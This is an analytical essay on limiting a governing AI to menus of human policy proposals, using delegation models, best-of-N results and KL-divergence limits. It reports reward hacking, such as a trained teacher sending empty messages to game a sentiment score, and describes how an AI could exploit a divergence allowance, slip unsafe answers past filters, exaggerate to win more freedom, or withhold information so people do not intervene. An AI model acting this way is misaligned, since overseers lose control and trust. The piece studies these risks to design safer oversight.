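*Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) uses the same set-up. The person in charge may permit only actions that she can name, which closely matches a menu of human proposals. If she could name every action, she would set a cap of 1 − 2*b*. Suppose instead that nobody chooses the cap, and people have proposed measures only up to a strictness of 1 − *L* because no earlier epidemic called for more. The AI's preferred response is then missing from the menu in a share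 *L* of situations. The following comparison is an original extension of the model, not a published result.

Full discretion again loses *b*². The menu makes no difference when the severity is below 1 − *L*. When the severity exceeds 1 − *L* by some amount *x*, the AI chooses the strictest measure on the menu, while people want 1 − *L* + *x* − *b*. The response is then off by *b* − *x*. Adding up the squared errors for every *x* from 0 to *L* gives

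*b*²*L* − *bL*² + *L*³/3.

Full discretion would have lost *b*²*L* in the same situations, so the restriction changes the total loss by

*L*³/3 − *bL*².

This is negative, and the restriction beats full discretion, exactly when *b* is greater than *L*/3. If the menu covers only the milder half of epidemics, *L* is 1/2, so the restriction beats full discretion only if *b* is greater than 1/6.

When an epidemic is slightly too severe for the menu, the lack of stricter measures helps people because it restrains an AI that would otherwise be too strict. Once the severity exceeds the menu's limit by more than 2*b*, the lack of these measures hurts people, because the response falls further below what they want than the unrestricted AI's response would have been above it. The loss grows with the square of the shortfall.

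With *b* at 0.1, full discretion always loses 0.0100, and the menu compares with it as follows:

| Share of situations the menu doesn't cover (*L*) | Loss with the menu |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0267 |
| 0.8 | 0.1167 |

If the share of situations the menu misses grew from zero by five percentage points a year, restricting the AI to this menu would do more harm than good after six years. At ten times that speed, it would take about seven months. With a better AI, the threshold is lower. When *b* is 0.02, the restriction does more harm than good once the menu misses more than 6% of situations, so progress in aligning AI makes an outdated menu harder to justify.

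*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* points out that even the best possible cap leaves both sides wanting a stronger response in the most extreme situations. When *b* is 0.1 and the cap is 0.8, this happens whenever the severity is above 0.9. People accept the cap because it helps them more often than it hurts them.

The result also depends on which policies are missing. Suppose people have proposed hand-washing campaigns and total lockdowns but nothing in between. The AI picks whichever is closer to what it wants, so its choice is sometimes milder than it would like and sometimes stricter. If the gap has width *w*, the loss rises by *w*³/12, whatever the value of *b*, so a gap in the middle of the menu offers no protection in this model. A gap covering half the range adds about 0.0104, which roughly doubles the loss when *b* is 0.1.

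These figures are averages that assume every severity is equally likely. By the worst-case standard of He and colleagues, an outdated menu can do much worse than full discretion. If the menu stops at 0.5 and the severity turns out to be 1, people want 0.9 and lose 0.16, which is 16 times what they would lose under full discretion.

### Catastrophes change the sum

The model's biggest omission is catastrophe. Its unrestricted AI is never wrong by more than *b*, so the worst mistake might be a curfew that starts an hour too early. But the main reason to restrict a governing AI is the fear that it will do far worse. *Random Cap* describes squared losses as mainly a mathematical convenience, because only the average and variance of the action then matter. With other preferences, the whole range of possible outcomes may matter, including very unlikely ones.

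Suppose that each decision by an unrestricted AI has a probability *k* of causing a catastrophe with a loss of *M*, and that the menu would have prevented it. The restriction then pays when

*bL*² + *kM* > *L*³/3.

With *b* at 0.1 and half the situations uncovered, the restriction causes a loss of 0.0167, excluding catastrophes. Doing nothing in the worst possible epidemic would cause a loss of 0.81. If a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 on this scale, the restriction is worthwhile once *k* exceeds about 1 in 60,000. Nobody can show that an AI is safer than that, so fear of catastrophe can easily outweigh a large loss in adequacy.

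A missing policy can also be catastrophic. An engineered virus could kill much of the population if the AI could choose only between two hygiene campaigns. If such disasters are as bad as those an unrestricted AI would cause, the menu makes people safer only if it prevents more disasters than it allows. The argument from catastrophe strongly favours the restriction in fields where existing policies can at least keep people alive, but is much weaker elsewhere.

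### How many proposals an unfamiliar problem needs

The epidemic model has no room for luck, since people either have proposed a measure or haven't. In practice, luck matters. Let *r* be the chance that a single human proposal is adequate. By the same reasoning as for catastrophes, a menu of *n* independent proposals includes at least one adequate policy with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, which reaches 95% at about 3/*r* proposals. The following calculation, also original, compares this length with the risk of catastrophe, keeping the chance *p* that a proposal is catastrophic at 1 in 100,000:

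| Chance that a proposal is adequate (*r*) | Proposals needed | Highest chance that the AI chooses a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 95% |
| 0 | No number is enough | Depends on the length |

For an ordinary problem, such as a shortage of nurses, perhaps one proposal in a hundred would be adequate. A menu of 300 is then almost certain to contain an adequate policy and carries little risk. When adequate proposals are as rare as catastrophic ones, a menu with a 95% chance of including an adequate proposal also has a 95% chance of including a catastrophic one. If nobody has noticed that companies can copy voters, *r*, the share of proposals that are adequate, may be zero. More proposals would then increase the risk without making an adequate policy any more likely.

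The catastrophe figures are upper limits, as before, but a selection process can come close to such a limit. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows this for language models. In the systems it analyses, a model writes many answers, a safety filter removes those that look dangerous, and a scoring program picks the best of the rest. In one case, 1% of answers are unsafe, get past the filter and outscore every safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time when it chooses from 100 answers, and 99% of the time when it chooses from 500. The filter's average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk, because the scoring program tends to pick the rare unsafe answers that the filter misses.

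Screening would still help a government. If officials caught 99 of every 100 catastrophic proposals, the limit for the menu of 300,000 would fall from 95% to 3%. But officials may also reject good proposals for being strange. If they rejected nine out of ten adequate ones, people would need to submit three million proposals for the same chance of success, and the limit would rise to 26%.

The estimate of 3/*r* is also optimistic, because it uses a single value of *r* for every problem. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on repeated security tests, warns that using an average success rate overstates how much repeated attempts will achieve. Suppose that 2% of proposals are adequate for half of a country's problems and none are for the other half. The average is 1%, so the estimate implies that 300 proposals give a 95% chance of an adequate policy. But they would almost always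 include one for a problem in the first half and never for one in the second, so the actual chance is only about 50%.

If each proposal has only a tiny chance of being adequate, an adequate one may not arrive before the deadline. If people submit 100 proposals a week, they need three weeks to collect 300 and almost six years to collect 30,000. If technology moved ten times as fast as it does now, those six years would bring nearly six decades' worth of change. The problem would probably have changed long before an adequate policy arrived.

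Research on language models suggests that the last gaps in the menu might close slowly. When a model makes repeated attempts at many problems, the share it never solves often shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this pattern depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. With an exponent of 1/2, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) adds that attempts which tend to fail together solve fewer problems than independent attempts would. Human proposers often think alike, so the same probably applies to them, although nobody has measured the size of the effect for public policy.

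### Recognising a rare good policy

Even if the right policy is on the menu, the AI has to recognise it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for language models. In best-of-*N*, a model writes *N* answers to a question, a separate program called a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The method works only as well as the scoring. Under the menu restriction, human proposers replace the language model, and the governing AI's ranking replaces the reward model's scores.

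Huang and colleagues measure how rarely a language model writes the answers that a better source would give. For each answer, they divide the probability that the better source gives it by the probability that the language model does. The coverage coefficient *C* is the average of this ratio over the better source's answers. To apply it to proposals, imagine a source that draws only from the adequate ones, in the same proportions as people submit them. If a share *r* of all proposals is adequate, this source gives each of them 1/*r* times as often as people do, so

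*C* = 1/*r*.

The coefficient is 100 if one proposal in a hundred is adequate, and infinite if none is.

Let *ε*² be the average squared difference between the reward model's scores and the true quality of the answers, over the answers the language model usually writes. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing, and any *C* of at least 16 that is possible for the language model, there is a case where the chosen answer falls short of the better source by at least

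¼ × √(*C* × *ε*²).

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the typical scoring error *ε* is only 0.01. If one proposal in 100 is adequate, the shortfall in such a case is at least 0.025. If one in 10,000 is adequate, it is at least 0.25, even though the AI's scores are just as accurate on average.

Rarity has this effect because unusual proposals barely change the average error. If the AI's scores were wrong by one point on one proposal in 10,000 and perfect on the rest, the average squared error would be 0.0001, a root-mean-square error of 0.01. An AI could therefore pass every test on ordinary policies and still score the few that would solve a new problem badly.

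This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how badly a particular AI will do. An AI that judges strange proposals as accurately as ordinary ones could avoid the problem entirely. But people can't tell from a good average score whether an AI can do this.

Best-of-*N* can also get worse as *N* grows. More answers reduce the risk that none of them is good, and the loss from that risk is roughly *C*/*N*. But they also include more answers that the reward model badly overrates, and in some cases the loss from those grows roughly like √(*N* × *ε*²), so quadrupling *N* would double it. In experiments with school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues used reward models to choose from up to 8,192 answers by the small language model Phi-3-Mini. Accuracy ended up 5.6% below that of a single unselected answer with the weakest reward model and 13.1% above it with the strongest.

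Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same rise and fall. On school mathematics, another small model's accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% once the reward model had 512 answers to choose from. When they lowered the scores of answers unlike the language model's usual ones, accuracy with 512 answers rose to 81.1%. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy with ordinary best-of-*N* fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, while choosing only by how familiar an answer looked kept it at 22.1%.

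A governing AI could similarly mark down unfamiliar proposals. This would be sensible in a stable society, but a new problem may need a kind of policy the AI has never seen. Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, a little like a quantilizer, that picks randomly among the high-scoring answers and favors higher scores. Its performance never falls below a guaranteed level, however long the list is. But that guarantee gets worse as *C* grows, because no method of choosing can make up for good answers being rare and hard to judge.

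The exact formulas don't carry over to human proposals. Huang and colleagues assume that every answer is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, whereas people copy each other and write what they expect the AI to like. Mathematics problems also have answers that anyone can check, unlike most policy questions. The reason for the failure still applies, though. Testing an AI on common proposals is weak evidence of how it will judge rare ones, and a longer menu gives it more chances to be wrong.

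People might reduce the danger by choosing their tests more carefully. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), developers check an imperfect judge against the true quality of selected answers. If they check few answers in a region where the final model later operates, the guarantee on that model becomes very weak. A government would therefore need to have people review the AI's forecasts for bizarre proposals as well as for next year's road budget. This review is useful only if people can tell whether a forecast is right, which is harder when the proposal is less like anything they have tried.

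### Delegating before anyone knows the problem

People must decide how much freedom to give the AI before they know which problems it will face. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* analyses this choice by separating how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how well its values match people's, and its "reach", meaning the options and problems available to it.

In one of its examples, Alice may open a box containing −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Her agent Bob can rule out one of the values before deciding. But his own payoff is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, so he sometimes opens the box when she wouldn't want him to. Averaged over all twelve cases, she would get about 1.92 if he decided for her, so his extra knowledge doesn't quite make up for his different aims.

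In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and aims as Alice but can also open two boxes that never lose money. Alice would average 0.67 per box with her three boxes, while Bob would average 1.90 with his five. Even if Bob kept 1 per box for himself, Alice would do better by delegating. So an agent with good enough options can be worth using even if its interests differ from those of the person it works for.

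The menu restriction lets people benefit from the AI's more accurate forecasts, but not from its ability to find policies that humans haven't proposed. As long as human proposals work reasonably well, better forecasts may be most of what people need. If the world changes so much that every human proposal would do harm, better forecasts only help the AI pick the least harmful one. But letting the AI go beyond human proposals can also be dangerous. A very capable AI might be able to manipulate people in ways no human can, or might bring about high-stakes situations that a human government would never have faced.

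If people keep the restriction until a serious gap appears, they will know what is at stake but will have to decide in a hurry, and the AI may be the only one able to explain why the menu is inadequate. An AI that wanted more freedom, like Armstrong and O'Rourke's Oracle, would have a reason to exaggerate. People who decide in advance know less about the problem but have more time to think, without anyone frightening them.

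People could also learn from experience whether to delegate. In preliminary simulations, a person who repeatedly chose between acting alone and delegating came to prefer whichever worked better. Learning this way is less useful when the stakes are high. A city could let an unrestricted AI run its traffic lights for a year and compare the queues with the previous year's, but no country could safely try the same experiment with its army.

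### Muddling through while the options last

People have never had a complete menu of policies, and most governments survive anyway. In his 1959 essay "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials do better to improve policy in small steps than to look for a perfect answer.

According to Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, Lindblom observed that administrators usually consider only policies slightly different from existing ones, because they lack time to analyse the rest. He also thought this was wise because, according to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he considered officials too ignorant of society to make large changes responsibly. If a small step fails, they can see what went wrong and try another.

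This is a good reply to the calculation with *r*, which required one proposal to solve the whole problem. In an ordinary recession, the AI might choose a slightly larger unemployment benefit, and people could see who was still struggling and propose an improvement a month later. Each proposal only has to be better than the last, which is much easier than being adequate from the start. A long series of imperfect choices could produce a policy that nobody would have thought of at the beginning.

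Policy can also change quickly through small steps. Social Science Works notes that critics confused Lindblom's view with conservatism, although a preference for small changes doesn't limit how often they are made. A governing AI could adopt a hundred small changes a year. Watney makes a similar case for AI policy in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, and wants institutions that can adapt quickly and keep mistakes "fixable, not permanent".

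However, muddling through works only if people can still act on what they learn. The University of Utah's *“Muddling Through”?*, an outline of the argument, acknowledges that the method neglects important alternatives and advises officials to keep future options open until they understand the situation better. But some options disappear whatever officials do. Once a company has won an election with copied voters, it can change who may submit proposals, and people who later think of the shared vote may no longer be allowed to propose it.

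Faster change closes such windows sooner. Suppose each year's worth of change at today's rate has a 10% chance of making a remedy useless, and people need two years to think of the remedy. It then has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of arriving in time. If technology changes ten times faster and people still need two years, they face twenty years' worth of change in that time, and the chance falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Muddling through could therefore serve a country well for centuries and then fail within a few years, even if people were as good at it as before.

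The same reasoning applies to an unrestricted AI, which might do something permanent on its first day. Irreversible problems are a reason to give the AI more options only if its own mistakes are less likely to be irreversible. Before taking that risk, people could look for a simple proposal that preserves their chance to fix the problem later. Someone who notices that copied voters might decide an election could propose that companies create no new copies until after the vote. This requires far less imagination than inventing a new voting system, so *r* should be much higher for this proposal. A pause has drawbacks, especially if rival countries keep copying, and it doesn't help with problems that people haven't noticed.

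## Broad instructions and predicted proposals as ways to fill gaps

A pause on copying helps only if somebody proposes it in time. To prepare for problems they haven't identified, people could propose broad policies that each cover many situations. They could also train a model to predict what human proposers would have submitted with more time, and let the governing AI choose among the predictions. In practice, both approaches can give the AI much of the freedom it would have with a formal power to propose, without granting it that power.

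### How a broad entry loosens the restriction

An entry such as "protect jobs" leaves the AI to decide what officials will actually do, so it adds to the menu every measure the AI could take in its name. In the society with copyable workers, people might submit any of these:

| Entry on the menu | What it would handle | What else the AI could do under it |
|---|---|---|
| "Companies must post a $10,000 bond for each copy of a worker" | The upkeep of copies | Nothing |
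| "If copies exceed 1% of the workforce, none may vote until parliament has debated the matter" | Copied voters, for a while | Nothing, though copies might wait years for a vote |
| "Nobody may gain political power by creating voters" | Copied voters, and similar tricks nobody has thought of | Penalise large families, on a strained reading |
| "In an emergency, take any necessary measure for 30 days" | Almost any sudden problem | Detain people or cancel an election |
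| "Do what best protects citizens" | Every problem | Record every home |

The only limit in the last entry is the AI's own judgement of what protects citizens. An AI that ignores privacy could start recording every home and correctly report that it had selected a human proposal, so the menu restriction would no longer limit what it does.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes this trade-off for AI agents in companies. It defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. Each action in the set must meet conditions on what the task means, what evidence the agent may use, what method it may follow and what authority it has. At the set's boundary the agent must ask, and outside the set it must refer the matter to someone or do nothing. If people make any condition stricter and change nothing else, the set can shrink but not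 grow. Similarly, making a menu entry stricter can never close a gap, and making one looser can never make people safer from the AI's errors.

Some conditions still rule out far fewer useful measures than others. Requiring every measure under a broad entry to be reversible within a month would exclude most of the disasters but few useful responses to a recession. Armesto and Kolb also suggest requiring more confidence for more serious actions. A state might want the AI to be 90% sure that a temporary tax cut falls within its instructions, and 99.9% sure for anything permanent. This requirement protects people from an AI that is unsure what they meant, but it does little about an AI with a value error, which may be confident and wrong.

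### When a standard is cheaper than a rule

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard required after they have acted. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

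Suppose a rule takes officials 1,000 hours to write and one hour to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and ten to apply. The rule takes 900 more hours at the start and saves nine hours per case, so it is cheaper overall after 100 cases. If 50 cases arise each year and the rule remains suitable for ten years, it will apply to 500 cases and easily repay the effort. If change is ten times faster, the rule may be obsolete after a year and 50 cases, which makes the standard cheaper. (The rule would still be worth writing if cases also arrived ten times as often.)

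A governing AI could apply a standard in seconds, which seems to strengthen the case for standards. The main drawback is that any error in the AI's values affects the result, because to apply "treat copies fairly", for example, it has to supply its own idea of fairness. A court could review the decision later, but in a fast-changing world its ruling might come too late to help.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A company planning to copy a worker knows what a $10,000 bond costs, but it would have to guess what the AI will consider fair.

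Rules also tend to cover too much or too little. The bond would not cover a company that trained a million slightly different minds instead of copying one, but it would apply to a hospital restoring a backup of its digital nurse after a fire. Kaplow treats this as a separate problem, because a rule can be as detailed as its authors like. People can often fix this by adding definitions and exceptions, without leaving more to the AI's judgement.

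### Who decides when the instructions run out

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what happens in every possible circumstance, and hardly anyone can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. They argue that the goals people give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers can't think of everything, and some of what they do think of is too expensive or difficult to specify.

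People also leave contracts incomplete on purpose. If they expect to know more later, they may plan to renegotiate or rely on a court to fill in the missing terms. A broad menu entry is also deliberately incomplete, so its effects depend heavily on who fills in the details.

A residual control right is the authority to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise work from the 1980s by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, who concluded that this right should go to the side whose decisions on matters not specified in the contract have the most effect on the joint result. If the manager of a firm makes nearly all the important decisions, the owner may do best to sell the firm to the manager.

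Under an ordinary menu, people keep the residual right, because existing law continues until somebody proposes a change. A catch-all transfers that right to the AI. The economic argument doesn't justify this transfer by itself, even though a very capable AI's decisions would probably matter most. A manager who buys a firm loses money when it does badly, whereas an AI loses nothing when its policies hurt people, unless its values already count that harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore compare selling the firm to the agent with giving a robot the true human utility function. A catch-all would be safe if the AI had no value error, but then the menu restriction would be unnecessary.

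Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole also distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to use that right. Citizens who told the AI to protect them could keep the formal authority to withdraw the instruction, but the AI would have the real authority if it alone understood what was going on. In their model, an agent has less reason to investigate when its principal knows enough to overrule it, so an AI with aims of its own might avoid learning or sharing things that would lead people to intervene.

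Broad instructions work reasonably well between humans because people understand much of what the instructions leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that people would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think alignment will require AI systems that can predict what a community would consider wrong, including the exceptions. For example, nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held medical equipment for dying patients.

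An AI that could do this would be much safer with a broad entry. It would infer that people object to cameras in their bedrooms even if nobody had listed bedrooms. It would have less evidence when a community has not yet formed a view. People have strong opinions about killing a worker and about deleting a file, but they may have no settled opinion about erasing one of a million nearly identical digital workers.

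Adding a numerical target can make a broad instruction worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs where only some of the work can be measured. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. An AI told to "protect citizens, as measured by deaths per year" might likewise neglect everything that doesn't affect the death rate.

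### Powers that switch on in an emergency

Constitutions have long included broad powers for emergencies, with mixed results. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend several basic rights to restore public order. President Hindenburg did so by decree in February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945. South Africa's present constitution makes such powers harder to keep. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last at most three months, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the Assembly's members.

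If a governing AI could declare an emergency itself, it might do so to gain more freedom. People could instead decide in advance what counts as one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing on a clearly defined event that marks the start of very rapid AI progress, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. It also suggests treaties on resources in space that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's economy. The parties to such agreements give up little if the event never happens.

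A trigger can respond to a symptom whose cause nobody has foreseen, although someone usually has to imagine a problem before writing a trigger for it. Suppose the menu says that if the electoral roll grows by more than 2% in a month, new registrations don't count until parliament has met. Its author may have been worried about forged papers, but the rule would also stop a company with a million copied voters. This can work without giving the AI any discretion. It would fail if the harm didn't affect anything officials already measure, and it would delay valid registrations if the roll grew for a good reason, such as a lower voting age.

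Time limits protect people less as change speeds up, because more can happen within 30 days. A shorter limit would protect them better, but it might expire before parliament could meet.

### What people can leave to a later AI

A catch-all postpones a decision until the AI has to make it, which is sometimes sensible. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree with the view that people should concentrate on aligning AI and let it solve everything else. They point out that someone who spends years looking for new drugs by hand will have achieved little if AI soon makes the search far faster, and they expect nanotechnology to arrive late enough that most people needn't prepare for it now.

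However, some problems will arrive before an AI can deal with them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and any more powerful AI that came later would then belong to the group. In other cases, the chance to solve a problem comes long before the problem does. The main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in almost 60 years, so decisions about space in the next few years might still apply when companies start mining asteroids. New institutions take years to negotiate, and many officials serve terms of several years.

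People may also be willing to share power only while they don't know who will have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one had won, it would no longer have a reason to share.

By these standards, a state could safely let the AI decide which new cancer drugs to pay for under a broad instruction to save as many years of life as the budget allows. The voting rights of copies, however, need a specific policy in advance. Most people would probably accept a rule against using copies to win elections if it were proposed before anyone owned many of them. After that, the company with the most copies would oppose the rule and might have the votes to block it.

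People also have to decide in advance which broad instruction takes priority when two conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if it must obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may violate the Constitution. The AI needs to know how sure it must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. A menu with both "protect public health" and "respect freedom of movement" would create the same kind of conflict during an epidemic.

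### Predicting what people would have proposed

A predictive model could let a state keep its policies specific without waiting for people to write them. The model would use past proposals to estimate how likely people are to submit each possible policy. It could generate thousands of plausible proposals in an hour.

The governing AI would then need a limit on how far it may depart from these predictions. AI developers already use one. They first train a language model to predict human text, then reward it for good answers while penalising or limiting its departure from the original predictor. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up, over all actions *a*,

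AI(*a*) × ln(AI(*a*) / predictor(*a*)),

where AI(*a*) and predictor(*a*) are the probabilities of the action under each. The unit is the nat. If the AI always does something to which the predictor gave a chance of 1 in 22,000, the divergence is ln 22,000, or about 10 nats. (A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth stays within ln 10, or 2.3 nats.) If the predictor gives an action no chance at all, the AI cannot take it without an infinite divergence.

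This would be good protection if the predictor were perfect. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how it can fail when the predictor has merely learned to imitate the people it stands in for.

Suppose people would never propose abolishing elections, but the predictor gives this a 1% chance because it can't be certain. It is still an excellent predictor, since the divergence of people's behaviour from its predictions is only about 0.01 nats. An AI that follows the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it, but will abolish elections 1% of the time. Because people never would, the AI's divergence from people is infinite. Training makes the predictor give some probability to everything people do, but doesn't prevent it from also giving some to things they never do.

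### Why the limit is loosest in new situations

Cohen and colleagues study a predictor that considers every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program could express. It starts by giving more weight to simpler hypotheses, then shifts weight toward those that fit the evidence.

For any hypothesis about human behaviour, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then predicts that people will pursue a particular goal as effectively as possible. Evidence from before the event cannot favour the original, so the predictor can give it more weight only because it is simpler. If the alternative takes *n* more bits to write down, it keeps at least 2^−*n* times the original's weight. When the event happens, the AI can begin to pursue that goal, and the predictor will still assign some probability to a human responding this way.

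Theorem 1 turns this into a limit. It covers any goal and any event that happens for the first time. From then on, there is a way of acting that comes as close as one likes to the highest score the AI could expect on the goal. Its total divergence from the predictor, over everything the AI does afterwards, is less than

*d* + *K*(goal) + *K*(event) + *K*(*v* × *ξ*),

apart from a conversion of units. *K* is the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. The constant *d* covers a small amount of code for searching through possible actions. In the last term, *v* is the score the AI aims for and *ξ* is the probability that the predictor gave to everything that has happened so far.

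The total doesn't depend on how decent the people were or how long the AI continues. More data about people helps only by using up simple events, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

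A very unusual day can have a very short description, such as "copies outnumber humans for the first time." Such days would be common in a fast-changing society, and they are also when the menu of human proposals is most likely to have a gap. The AI would have the most freedom to pursue the wrong goal just when people had no adequate proposal of their own.

A limit that looks strict for one decision may also be loose over many. With an allowance of 1 nat per decision, the AI could choose with certainty a policy to which the predictor assigned a 37% chance. Over 1,000 decisions, the allowance adds up to 1,000 nats, or about 1,440 bits, which is the length of a 180-character computer program. The AI could save most of that total for one unprecedented day.

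No real system considers every computable hypothesis, and an AI would have to be clever enough to find the strategy that exists according to the theorem. A small enough lifetime limit would prevent the problem, but it would also keep the AI close to what people would do unaided.

### The teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2024 on Mixtral, a language model then nearly state of the art. One copy of Mixtral played a student, and they trained another AI to play the teacher. The teacher's reward was a separate program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the teacher could depart from Mixtral's predictions by a total of at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

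With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the program rated as neutral, so the teacher received 0.5 each time. The teacher used much of its allowance in the first few turns. By then the conversation had a pattern of empty messages, so Mixtral itself predicted more of them, and the teacher could continue while using almost no more of its allowance. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less consistently.

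When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it chose the untrained Mixtral over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 88.7%. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the 10-nat teacher had probably moved further from real human behaviour than its limit was meant to allow.

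The experiment shows that an AI can use a small allowance to switch to a simple, inhuman pattern and then stay there. It doesn't test the claim that the best strategies for an advanced AI would be simple to describe, because silence was simple for other reasons. The models were much weaker than current ones, although a stronger AI would presumably be better at finding such patterns.

Later work tried to improve the scoring instead of the limit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give cautious scores to answers it might overrate. A language model trained on these scores won 40.8% of its comparisons with no penalty for departing from the predictor and 36.0% with one, although it diverged much further without the penalty (114.0 nats, compared with 11.6). A governing AI that rated policies as cautiously might not need to stay so close to predicted human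 proposals, but somebody would still have to make its ratings cautious about untried kinds of policy.

### Asking for help, and waiting for the answer

Cohen and colleagues recommend a different kind of predictor, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) developed for imitating a person. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about what the person would do, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the predictor asks the person to decide with the remaining probability.

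Suppose two hypotheses remain about how people would respond to copied voters:

| | Shared vote | Limited permits |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 60% | 40% |
| Hypothesis B | 20% | 80% |
| Lowest of the two | 20% | 40% |

The predictor would propose the shared vote 20% of the time, propose permits 40% of the time, and ask the remaining 40% of the time. If either hypothesis is correct, it never proposes anything more often than people would. If people would certainly never propose abolishing elections, the correct hypothesis assigns this zero probability, so the lower of the two probabilities is zero. A governing AI with a finite limit on its divergence from this predictor could then never abolish them. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

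Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. They also prove that requests for help become rarer over time, but the proof is much less reassuring than the simulation. If all the hypotheses start equally likely, their formula only limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 10^50.

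The guarantee requires the correct hypothesis to be among those the predictor considers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this assumption will often be unrealistic. It is especially doubtful when the predictor must model a whole society of proposers who are changing their minds about a new technology. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues also knew of no practical way to build such a predictor for large models. They thought comparing several models might help, but hesitated to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic.

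Even a perfect version would bring back the delay that prediction was meant to avoid. Plausible hypotheses about people disagree mainly about unprecedented matters, so the predictor will ask mainly when the world has changed. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions a year and asks about 4% of them, and a panel of citizens can answer 50 questions a year. The panel can answer all 40 questions. If the AI has to make ten times as many decisions, it will ask 400 questions and 350 will go unanswered every year, even if the share of unfamiliar decisions doesn't rise. The fallback would apply until the panel answered.

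The AI's questions could still alert people to problems they might have missed. For example, it could ask what they would propose now that a company can copy voters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to ask could even indicate good values, because a badly aligned AI loses more when people overrule it. But such an AI could ask often about harmless matters and not ask about the rest.

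### Which gaps each approach fills

| Why there is no adequate policy | Conditional rules and emergency powers | Standards and catch-alls | Predicted proposals | Prediction that asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed the problem | Only if a symptom triggers them | Yes, if the AI notices it | Rarely | Sometimes, because the question reveals it |
| Nobody has imagined the remedy | No, but a pause gives people time | Yes | Only if more attempts would have produced it | Only if the people asked can think of one |
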